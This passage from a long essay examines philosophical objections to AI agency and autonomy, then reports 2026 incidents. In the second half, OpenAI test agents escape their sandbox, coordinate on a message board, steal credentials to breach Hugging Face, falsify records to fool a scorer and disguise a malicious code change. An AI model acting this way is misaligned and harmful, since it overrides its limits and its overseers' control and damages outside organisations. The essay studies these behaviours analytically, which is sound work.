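In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave an account of when it makes sense to describe a thing as pursuing a goal. He distinguished three ways of predicting a thing's behaviour. We can use its physics, its design, or the assumption that it will do whatever best serves its goals given its information, which he called the intentional stance. A good chess player can often predict a strong program's next move by asking which move is best, but nobody could predict it by calculating what each transistor will do.

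Dennett thought being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires. Searle thought it shows only that a thing behaves as if it had them. The argument about danger is compatible with both views, because the prediction is equally accurate whichever is right.

A heat-seeking missile is a good test case. Many guided missiles use a rule called proportional navigation. The missile measures how fast the direction to its target is rotating and turns at a rate proportional to that rotation. If the direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the two will collide. When the target swerves, the direction starts to rotate again and the missile turns to cancel the rotation.

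A pilot can describe all this by saying that the missile wants to hit the engine. This description is useful until the pilot releases a flare and the missile turns towards it. It is more accurate to say that the missile wants to hit the hottest thing in view. Searle could correctly reply that the missile wants nothing, but the pilot would still need to evade it.

However, a missile pursues one fixed aim for a short time by moving a few fins. It can't look for more fuel, wait for a better moment or mislead the people who launched it. A takeover would require open-ended planning, in which software chose its own intermediate goals in situations nobody had prepared it for and worked towards them for months. The missile shows that steering towards a target requires no consciousness, but not whether open-ended planning does.

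MIRI concedes that good planning might require consciousness, because nobody understands consciousness well enough to say what it contributes to human planning. If it is required, unconscious software will plan badly, and its behavior will show this. If it isn't, software can plan well without being conscious, so its lack of consciousness protects nobody. Searle's argument therefore can't replace evidence about what machines can do.

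Some software pursues goals more flexibly than the missile does. Chess programs work within fixed rules, but they find intermediate steps that no programmer wrote down, such as giving up a queen to win several moves later. AI systems can now go further by completing research tasks for which nobody has listed the possible moves. These tasks are still far shorter and more closely defined than a takeover would be, but anyone who thinks longer tasks require consciousness has to explain why these did not.

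### Definitions of agency without a mind

The intentional stance is also too easy to apply. We could say that a rock wants to stay where it is, and we would predict its behaviour very accurately. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed a stricter test, under which a system is an agent if it would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, when those actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

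The worked example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, while one that chooses left finds it with probability 0.3. If somebody changes the odds so that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.9, these figures swap. A mouse that has had the chance to learn about the change will now go left, which is evidence that it was going right to get the cheese.

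Kenton and colleagues turned this test into an algorithm. It identifies which variables in a system are decisions, and which are the goals those decisions serve, from the results of experiments in which researchers alter how one part of the system affects another. Researchers don't have to specify beforehand where the agent is, and no step refers to experience.

The table applies the test to a thermostat, two kinds of chess program and an agent built on a language model. The thermostat example comes from Kenton and colleagues, and the others are the author's.

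| System | How the effect of its actions changes | Does the existing system adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The heater now cools the room | No. It keeps the heater on while the room gets colder. |
| Chess program that looks up moves in a stored table | Stalemate now counts as a win | No. It plays the same moves as before. |
| Chess program that searches ahead | Stalemate now counts as a win, and an engineer enters the new rule | Yes. It starts to play for stalemate. |
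| Language-model agent | The "archive" command now deletes files and the "delete" command archives them | Normally yes, if it reads a notice about the change. |

The result for the thermostat changes if we include the people who designed it. If they had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have wired the thermostat differently, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer adapts.

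The two chess programs could play identical games under the normal rules, but only the one that searches ahead could count as an agent. Even that is debatable, since an engineer who enters a new rule has arguably altered the program rather than informed it. The language-model agent is a clearer case because it can read about the change in plain English, as a person would, and choose a different command, even though its network may be as fixed as any other finished policy.

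Philosophers have proposed other definitions of agency that do not require a mind. Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, distinguishes systems by how developers train them. In supervised learning, a system learns to match examples of correct outputs. In reinforcement learning, it can also learn how its outputs affect what happens next, so it may accept a poor position now for a better one later. Butlin argues that reinforcement learning therefore produces agents, while supervised learning does not. Butlin (2023) goes further, arguing that we may reasonably describe systems as acting for reasons if they use a model of their environment to search ahead.

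Butlin disagrees with Kenton's group about a policy that has finished training, because Butlin looks at what shaped the policy and Kenton's group looks at whether it can still change. Today's language models are mixed cases for Butlin, because developers first train them to predict text and then use reinforcement learning to make them better at tasks.

*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead identifies agency with the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. A chess program that searches ahead has a form of this ability, but a thermostat does not.

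Whether software is an agent may not have a useful yes-or-no answer. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, treats agency as a profile with several dimensions: how goal-directed a system is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it can plan and whether it acts for reasons. A missile, for example, has a large direct effect on the world but almost no ability to plan, while a chess program plans well but affects only a board. The expectation of a decisive superintelligence depends on a system that ranks high in planning, autonomy and effect together, so showing that a program meets a minimal definition of agency does little to support it.

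Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI has genuine agency. One of their reasons is that it operates within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". That describes a missile well but is less convincing for a language-model agent, which can receive a new objective with every request and work out the steps itself, even if it never chooses its ends and so lacks self-government.

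### Characters without lasting goals

A different objection concerns the behaviour of language models rather than their inner life. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds suggested in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. A model trained on human writing can continue a conversation as a helpful assistant, a villain or a frightened robot. If it produces the sentence "I want to survive", that is what such a character would say. People can then use words such as "belief" and "goal" about the character without treating the model as human.

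Shanahan and colleagues thought that even comparing a language model to an actor implied too much commitment to one character. An actor studies one part in advance, whereas a language model is more like a performer in improvised theatre. At each point, a range of characters fits the conversation so far, and each new line narrows that range. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and sticks to it. A model need not have settled on an object, even if its output states that it has. If the user regenerates the final answer several times, each version may name a different object that fits the earlier answers.

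The missile example doesn't answer this objection, because a language model's goals may change, while a missile's target stays the same. The argument from instrumental convergence depends on a goal that lasts long enough to make money or computing power worth acquiring. That condition may not hold if a model's goals belong to the characters it plays and those characters change with the conversation.

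But a role can be dangerous even if it is temporary. Shanahan and colleagues themselves acknowledge that someone tricked by a chatbot into sending real money to a real bank account will take little comfort from learning that it was playing a role. Developers also train their models towards one consistent assistant character, and reinforcement learning on long tasks rewards a model for finishing them. Even if the goal doesn't persist inside the model, the surrounding software can store it in a file and supply it at every step, much as successive shifts of workers can complete a building from one set of plans.

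Research on how stable these goals and preferences are has given mixed results, partly because researchers measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that a single utility scale fitted the choices better in larger, more capable models. Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, compared the attitudes simulated people expressed when questioned with their later behavior in conversation, and found significant inconsistencies across model families and sizes. A model can therefore answer a questionnaire consistently and still behave in ways that don't fit its answers.

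In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) tested conduct more directly by giving agents a goal and then exposing them to competing objectives. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and developers have had a strong commercial reason to reduce drift since then, because customers don't want an agent that forgets its task.

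The researchers assigned the goal in that experiment. An agent that keeps an assigned goal throughout a task has the persistence that operational autonomy requires, but this is not evidence that it carries a goal of its own from one conversation to the next. The preferences in *Utility Engineering* come closer to being the models' own, but choosing an outcome in a questionnaire takes no effort, and a model may never act to bring that outcome about.

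Unstable goals would not make a model safe either. If the role-play account is right, a developer who tests the assistant character learns little about what the same model would do after a hostile document had led it to play a different character.

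## The objection that software does not govern itself

A program can meet a definition of agency and still differ from a person in ways that many philosophers think matter more. It did not choose its goals, it has no life to maintain, and people built it, run it and make money from it. Each of these facts is the basis of an objection to the idea of an autonomous superintelligence, and none of these objections depends on Searle's view that software has no mind.

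### Autonomy as setting one's own ends

In Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy, a being is autonomous if it acts on a law that it gives itself through its own reason. Doing whatever it most wants is not enough. Kant gives the example of a shopkeeper who never overcharges a child. If the shopkeeper is honest only because a reputation for cheating would lose him customers, he is acting on his wish for profit. He acts autonomously only if he is honest because he sees that he ought to be.

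No current AI system plausibly meets this standard, because its general aims come from training and its tasks come from users. *Limits of Autonomy* (Bryson, 2026) describes the idea of robots that determine their own behaviour as probably "a total anthropomorphic myth". But an agent can do harm without being autonomous in Kant's sense, as a conscript does when he shoots people on orders he never questions.

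In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) used the idea of self-government to argue against the danger itself. They examined an argument with two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

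The premise about superintelligence concerns general intelligence, meaning human intelligence taken further. People can ask whether a goal is worth having and drop it if it isn't. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. A superintelligence should be better than people at reconsidering its goals, so it might well give up a goal such as making paperclips.

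The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. That ability is compatible with any goal, but Müller and Cannon doubt that it alone could threaten humanity. Programs that play chess and Go far better than people already have this ability, but they apply it only to the game.

Writers who call such a program dangerous imagine that it does consider things outside the game. Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. In the usual story, it realises that it can't win if somebody turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it never realises that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that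 the program would realise the first set of things but not the second. They concede that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly, but deny that superintelligence would be the cause.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could consider every thought on the list. But its only standard of importance is winning at Go, and by that standard the claim that something else is more important is false. Greater intelligence would make that claim harder to accept, just as it makes it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

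For the same reason, a paperclip maximiser that considered switching its goal to preserving ecosystems would normally decide against it, since it would judge the switch by the number of paperclips. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser makes the switch, and promises to maintain a heap of 100 quadrillion paperclips if it does. The maximiser then rewrites its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips. Häggström's closest human comparison for such dedication is a drug addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for the next dose.

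This is a good answer for a system with one fixed final goal. A program can widen its search for ways to win without acquiring a second standard for judging whether winning matters. But Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of this kind. The assumption would fail if three disputed claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent being can discover them, and that any such being will act on them once it knows them.

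Kant would have supported the claim about action, since he held that more rational beings have a stronger motive to act morally. David Hume thought that people act on a belief only if they also have some desire. Häggström doubts that all three claims are true, but thinks the probability that they are is above zero, which lowers the risk without removing it.

People might not be safe even if all three were true. Häggström notes that if morality required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence would have reason to turn human brains into something that produces more pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon themselves think some arguments favour human extinction as the ethically best outcome, though they do not advocate that position.

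Training could also leave a system with several vague, conflicting goals, as people have, rather than a single final goal, and the system might change them considerably on reflection. Häggström, crediting the researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures a system's goal moving through the space of possible goals until it settles. It could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, or in only one place if every intelligent being converges on one objective morality. There may instead be a limited number of resting points, some much better for people than others. A machine that revised its goals this way would be closer to governing itself and harder for its makers to steer.

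### Life and self-maintenance

Another tradition, which draws on biology, ties agency to the way living things keep themselves going. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply three conditions, all of which a bacterium swimming towards sugar meets:

- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself. A bacterium's metabolism makes its parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings.
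- Normativity: the system has its own standards of success. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad, because sugar keeps it going and poison breaks it down.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of what it does. The bacterium swims, whereas a hospital patient in a nurse's care may benefit without acting at all.

A language model depends on people to maintain it, gets its standards from an outside training process, and does nothing until it receives a prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and has to leave himself notes. They accept that software which stores plans, checks results and operates tools brings the model closer to being the source of its own actions, but it still has nothing at stake. They conclude that the model is an automaton, a system that can work without supervision but cannot define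 its own identity and norms.

This view implies that things can go well or badly for a bacterium but not for a language model. That may affect what people owe to machines, but it has little bearing on the harm machines could do. A bacterium has goals because it has to stay alive, but according to the argument from instrumental convergence, having a goal is enough to give a system a reason to stay in operation. If that argument is right, software with nothing of its own at stake could still resist shutdown to finish a task.

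Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the lack of autonomy may be a safety feature, since a system that makes its own norms is "open to revolt". They leave open the empirical question of whether language models can perform as if they were agents, and do not rule out that digital systems could one day become genuine agents.

Others in this tradition are more confident about the future. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that agency and cognition are fundamentally not computational. The editorial *Varieties of agency* summarises their argument: agency emerges in organisms to solve the problem of what is relevant in a situation, and an algorithm has no genuine agency because it has no such problem to solve. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) states in its subtitle that artificial agents "are not (and won't be) proper agents".

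If a proper agent is by definition one whose situation matters to it, the forecast may well be true, but no performance test could refute it. The forecast limits what machines can do only if having nothing at stake also prevents them from working out what is relevant to a task. The evidence of 2026 counts against this, since AI systems could hardly complete the research tasks they now do without separating relevant facts from irrelevant ones. *Realize What Matters* (2026) also translates the theory of relevance realisation into computational principles for organising large amounts of information.

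Barandiaran and Almendros made claims that are easier to test. They wrote that by mid-2025 language models still scored far below people on tests of agents, including ARC-AGI-3. They also warned that errors build up when no person is there to correct them, and gave the example of a recipe carried out with 98 per cent accuracy that still ends in disaster. If each step has a 98 per cent chance of being right and nothing fixes the mistakes, a task of 100 steps succeeds only about 13 per cent of the time.

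ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The best system scored about 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. In September the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that this model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The difference fits the comparison with *Memento*, because much of the ability to act depends on the software around the model. But anybody who had to stop such a system would face the model and its software together. These scores refute a general claim that language models can't act effectively, but they don't remove every doubt about a takeover, because games are much simpler than months of planning in the outside world.

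Landgrebe and Smith (2025) make the boldest prediction, arguing in both the first and second editions of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of the brain and central nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can model such a system in a form that can run on a computer. The University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) quotes Smith as saying that overcoming these barriers would take a mathematical revolution more significant than the invention of calculus.

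If Landgrebe and Smith are right about the brain, no computer can reproduce one. That would rule out a computer equalling human intelligence only if reproducing the brain were the only way to do so. Chess programs beat every human player without modelling a brain. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a similar case. Critics such as the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that common sense depends on bodily skills that no machine could have, but language models have since passed tests of common sense without having bodies.

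As of 2026, no AI system has clearly equalled people in every domain, so nothing has refuted Landgrebe and Smith outright. But their two reasons don't identify a specific ability at which progress should stop, and machines have kept gaining abilities without the mathematical revolution that Smith described.

### The people behind the machine

Talk of autonomous machines can also hide the people who build, deploy and profit from them. Wong (2025) complains that much of the literature assumes that artificial systems are agents, and cites Luciano Floridi as an example. Floridi and J. W. Sanders had earlier offered criteria for artificial agents in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). In their account, an agent interacts with its environment, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. They added that whether a system counts as an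 agent depends on the level of detail in which it is described. They held that an artificial agent could be accountable for a harm, as its source, without being responsible for it in the way a person is.

Floridi (2023), in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, applies the idea of artificial agency to language models. He denies that they think, reason or understand, but points out that they can improve what they do through reinforcement learning, unlike a sea wave, which affects the world but cannot learn to do so better. He concludes that "we have liberated agency from intelligence" and expects people to become "shepherds of AI systems".

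If Floridi is right, a machine could act effectively without understanding anything, and its lack of understanding would hardly make it safer. His critics object more to the suggestion that the machine acts independently of people. Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, describes ChatGPT as a hugely expensive engineering exercise that firms with billions of dollars at stake constantly monitor and direct. *The Material Agency of a Large Language Model* (2025) points to the hidden network of workers and technology companies behind such a model. Floridi himself mentions contractors in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour labelling harmful content for ChatGPT's training. Barandiaran and Almendros would reverse his phrase and call language models collective intelligence without agency.

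In *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) call the neglect of the people who build and use software "sociotechnical blindness". A trading program by itself is only lines of code. It affects the world as part of a stock exchange, where people install it and treat its output as a bid. Johnson and Verdicchio compare Bostrom's scenario to a global exchange on which bots go on trading after people have lost interest in making money and the shares no longer represent any companies. They also discuss Omohundro's example of a chess robot that kills whoever tries to unplug it, and object that somebody had to give the robot the means to hold a knife and find its victim, or at least the tools to acquire those skills.

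Johnson and Verdicchio think the word "autonomy" makes this mistake easier. Engineers who call a machine autonomous may mean only that its programmer can't know the exact result in advance, or that it moves around by itself, as a robot vacuum cleaner does. Other people take them to mean that the machine has free will and interests of its own. Bryson presented pilot results in which making a robot more transparent helped people understand it, made it seem less autonomous, and strengthened their sense of human control.

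Johnson and Verdicchio are right that a dangerous system would exist only because of decisions people had made, and those people would be responsible for it. But they might feel in control of the system and still be unable to stop it. The owner of a large dog chose and trained it, and may have to pay for what it does, but may be unable to hold it back when it attacks. The staff of Knight Capital were likewise responsible for its faulty trading code, but they did not control what the code did once it was running.

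The usual conditions for responsibility help explain how a person can be responsible for something they no longer control. Müller and Cannon describe one condition about what the person should have known when acting, and another requiring that the person could respond to reasons for and against the action. A developer who gives an agent access to a company's bank account may meet both conditions when making that decision. An hour later, the agent may be moving money faster than the developer can follow. The developer no longer has control but is still responsible because of the earlier decision.

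Johnson and Verdicchio largely accept this. They write that inadequately bounded AI "can go out of human control", and that the more people depend on it, the greater the consequences of switching it off will be. They advise readers to "follow the humans", especially those who decide when a system has been tested enough. This is sound advice about whom to hold to account, and it is more urgent after the incidents of 2026, in which agents went beyond their instructions. Their question about the knife also has an ordinary commercial answer, which is that developers give agents web browsers, programming tools and access to online services because agents are more useful with them.

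The humans who control AI systems could also pose a danger, even if the systems never rebel. Barandiaran and Almendros warn that AI agents might bring "super-agency" to a privileged few, because running them well takes so much computing power. They add that such systems remove people, who can disobey, from the sources of power. A ruler who can replace soldiers and clerks with obedient software may no longer need their cooperation.

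### Which claims the objections would defeat

Kant's definition of autonomy doesn't undermine any of the five claims in the expectation, because a system can be an agent without choosing its ends. Müller and Cannon's dilemma would be a stronger objection if it were sound. A merely instrumental system that never looked beyond its assigned task would not turn its capability into power or escape containment. A generally intelligent system might do both, so all five claims could be true of it, but reflection might lead it to treat people well.

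The argument from living systems would defeat the claim that a superintelligence would be an agent only if self-maintaining systems alone could pursue goals effectively in the outside world. If the argument is just a proposal about how to use the word "agent", it defeats none of the claims. Landgrebe and Smith's argument would defeat the claim that AI capability would jump, because AI would never reach the human level from which a takeoff starts. The other claims would then not apply, because there would be no superintelligence.

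Johnson and Verdicchio's point about responsibility does not refute any of the five claims. Their point about dependence would refute the claims about power and containment if machines always needed people to keep them running and those people could recognise the danger and withdraw their help in time.

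## What AI agents have done beyond their instructions

An AI agent that needs a person's help every few minutes has little operational autonomy. METR's time horizon, proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the usual measure of how far agents have moved past that stage. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's researchers timed people on a set of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated each model's horizon from its success rates. OpenAI's o3, then among the most capable models, had a 50 per cent time horizon of around 110 minutes.

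The time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it, so a model might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for unsupervised work. If a project consists of five tasks in a row, each as long as the model's time horizon, and nobody corrects its failures, the model would complete the project about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵).

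In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, nearly nine times the figure for o3. A time horizon is the task length at which a model is expected to fail half the time. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable because they are at the limit of what its set of tasks can measure. When a model completes most of the longest tasks, the results can't show how much longer its time horizon is. METR (2026) had revised the set in January and re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error, which supports the earlier estimates for those models.

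In November, METR released a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit METR's earlier trend of a doubling about every four months.

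The models did much worse at tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff thought none of the results were useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the time horizon greatly overstates what AI can do on real research tasks. He relies on OpenAI and Google data about how their staff use AI. He finds that the length of task AI could handle inside OpenAI at 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He attributes part of the gap to benchmarks, because tests that a computer can mark tend to leave out the messier parts of a job.

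This is a good reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as two days of ordinary office work. It is less reassuring about computer break-ins, because an agent usually gets immediate feedback on whether it has got into a system.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet and the other agents.

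The fullest accounts of what happened are OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

There had been signs of trouble for two months. In May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in a shared software store asking other agents to upload the file. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By late May, some agents had used the store to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity. In late June, agents took administrator control of the store. Staff traced a security alert to the test responsible, but the on-call team advised them that they didn't need to stop it. The store broke down under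 the agents' traffic on 4 July. OpenAI replaced it, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July.

The next evening, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a new way to leave messages in the store and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

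Within hours of the first message, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without attacking the program. OpenAI's automated scorer would have accepted the flag, but the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They spent the next few days looking for deceptive ways to pass a check that OpenAI had never set up. One agent became a coordinator after an earlier agent with the same task passed on its notes. It handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

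As part of this project, the agents went to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for records of other ExploitGym runs. On 10 July, an agent found and shared login credentials that were exposed on the internet. The next day, agents combined such credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's software to break in. About 700 agents eventually took part. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands in one part of the company's systems to having administrator-level access in several. They also downloaded private data and four private code repositories.

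Most of the attack stopped before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, shut down at the same time. The investigators think an outside process probably ended their runs, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some noticed that their credentials had stopped working and decided to wait, and one reported the problem on the message board.

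Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The company blamed an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose it was (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

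On 19 July, a separate alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in its research systems. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the break-in. OpenAI thus identified its own agents as the likely attackers a week after the attack ended. It stopped the active tests and, by 25 July, all training and use of the research model mainly responsible.

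### What the agents were after

The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, so the investigators could compare what the agents did with the reasons they gave. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
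| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, but the overall pattern matches the messages. The agents were trying to pass a test, and most of them treated information about the scorer as useful for passing it.

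Many also recognised that nobody had authorised the attack. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Recognising this very rarely changed what they did. One agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part, while another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

At least 20 per cent of the agents studied also considered falsifying records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent succeeded. These were small, obvious tests, and in every case the investigators saw, the stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. One agent did try to deceive people, however, when it used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description.

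The agents' strangest behavior seems to be how much they did for one another. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks or end their runs, because the results might help the group. Often they thought they had little to lose. An agent that had already seen its flag expected the scorer to disqualify it, so it might decide its remaining time was worth more to others. The investigators did not notice any agents taking the group's help while avoiding their share of the common work.

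These findings all come from six days of work at OpenAI's offices, on more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The investigators stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that wanting companies to stay willing to invite outsiders had affected some of their decisions about the text.

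### Other incidents in 2026

The Hugging Face attack was the largest of several incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

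These cases suggest that the behaviour is not limited to one research model. Wijk and colleagues also note that agents from other companies have set up improvised message boards. But most of the detailed evidence comes from cybersecurity tests, in which developers ask models to break into systems, so it cannot show how often agents exceed their instructions in ordinary work.

### Explaining the behaviour

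Chan and colleagues treat the Hugging Face incident as an example of AI systems getting around containment, and warn that more capable systems might continue operating outside their developers' systems. There is a good case that the incident was an early form of the behaviour that writers on AI risk predicted. The agents sought credentials, outside computing power and control of the scoring process in order to pass a test, as the argument from instrumental convergence would suggest.

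The prediction about survival fits the agents' behaviour less well. An agent that cared only about its own task should have avoided anything likely to end its run while it could still succeed, but some agents gave up a great deal of remaining time. This makes more sense if they were acting for the group, though they also tended to think their own chances were poor. Acting for the group would hardly make many agents easier to control, because agents that help one another can attempt things that none could do alone.

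Others see the behaviour as over-eager pursuit of an assigned task. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's technical account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and described it as somewhat cautious. OpenAI's figures support part of this explanation. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of those the agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had longer to work.

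Fortune went further and suggested that the AI did not know it was hacking. The investigation published a month later makes that hard to believe, because the agents' reasoning often shows that they knew they were exceeding their task. Over-eagerness is a fair description of the motive, provided it doesn't imply an innocent misunderstanding, and it is compatible with instrumental convergence. The two explanations differ mainly in whether they lead one to expect that better tasks and training will remove the behaviour, as over-eagerness suggests, or that more capable agents will get better at it, as instrumental convergence suggests.

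Human mistakes also explain much of what the agents did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The company had also given the agents impossible tasks by accident and let them share a service they could use to communicate. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that agents were over a hundred times less likely to compromise systems outside their task when they ran with its ordinary product software and instructions. The result is preliminary and comes from the company itself, but it suggests that the software and instructions agents run with strongly affect their behavior.

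Poor isolation explains how the agents got out, but OpenAI's findings about training better explain why they tried. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website had no such option. The agent took control of the underlying computer, changed the time there and was also rewarded. Unauthorised probing of this kind became more common over one of the training runs behind the research model.

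OpenAI had thus been unintentionally reinforcing the behaviour. This human failure is harder to correct than a badly configured network because developers want agents that persist and find clever shortcuts, and OpenAI admits that good shortcuts are difficult to distinguish from forbidden ones during training.

OpenAI's account is plausible, but the outside investigators did not test it. Their agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR has said a full investigation of such an incident should cover both questions and could take weeks or months.

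### Aims, escape and speed

The agents' main aim came from the test. They devised their own intermediate steps, but the published evidence does not show them adopting a lasting aim unrelated to the tasks OpenAI had set. The closest thing to an exception is their willingness to help one another, which one agent noted in its reasoning was not part of the task's instructions. OpenAI thinks this willingness came from training in which models worked together through an official tool.

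An aim can still outlast the agent pursuing it. The first agent on the main message board passed its research to a successor, which organised hundreds of others. A later group of agents found the board after 13 July and adopted some of its methods. The board stored the project's plans, so the project could continue without any agent having a long memory.

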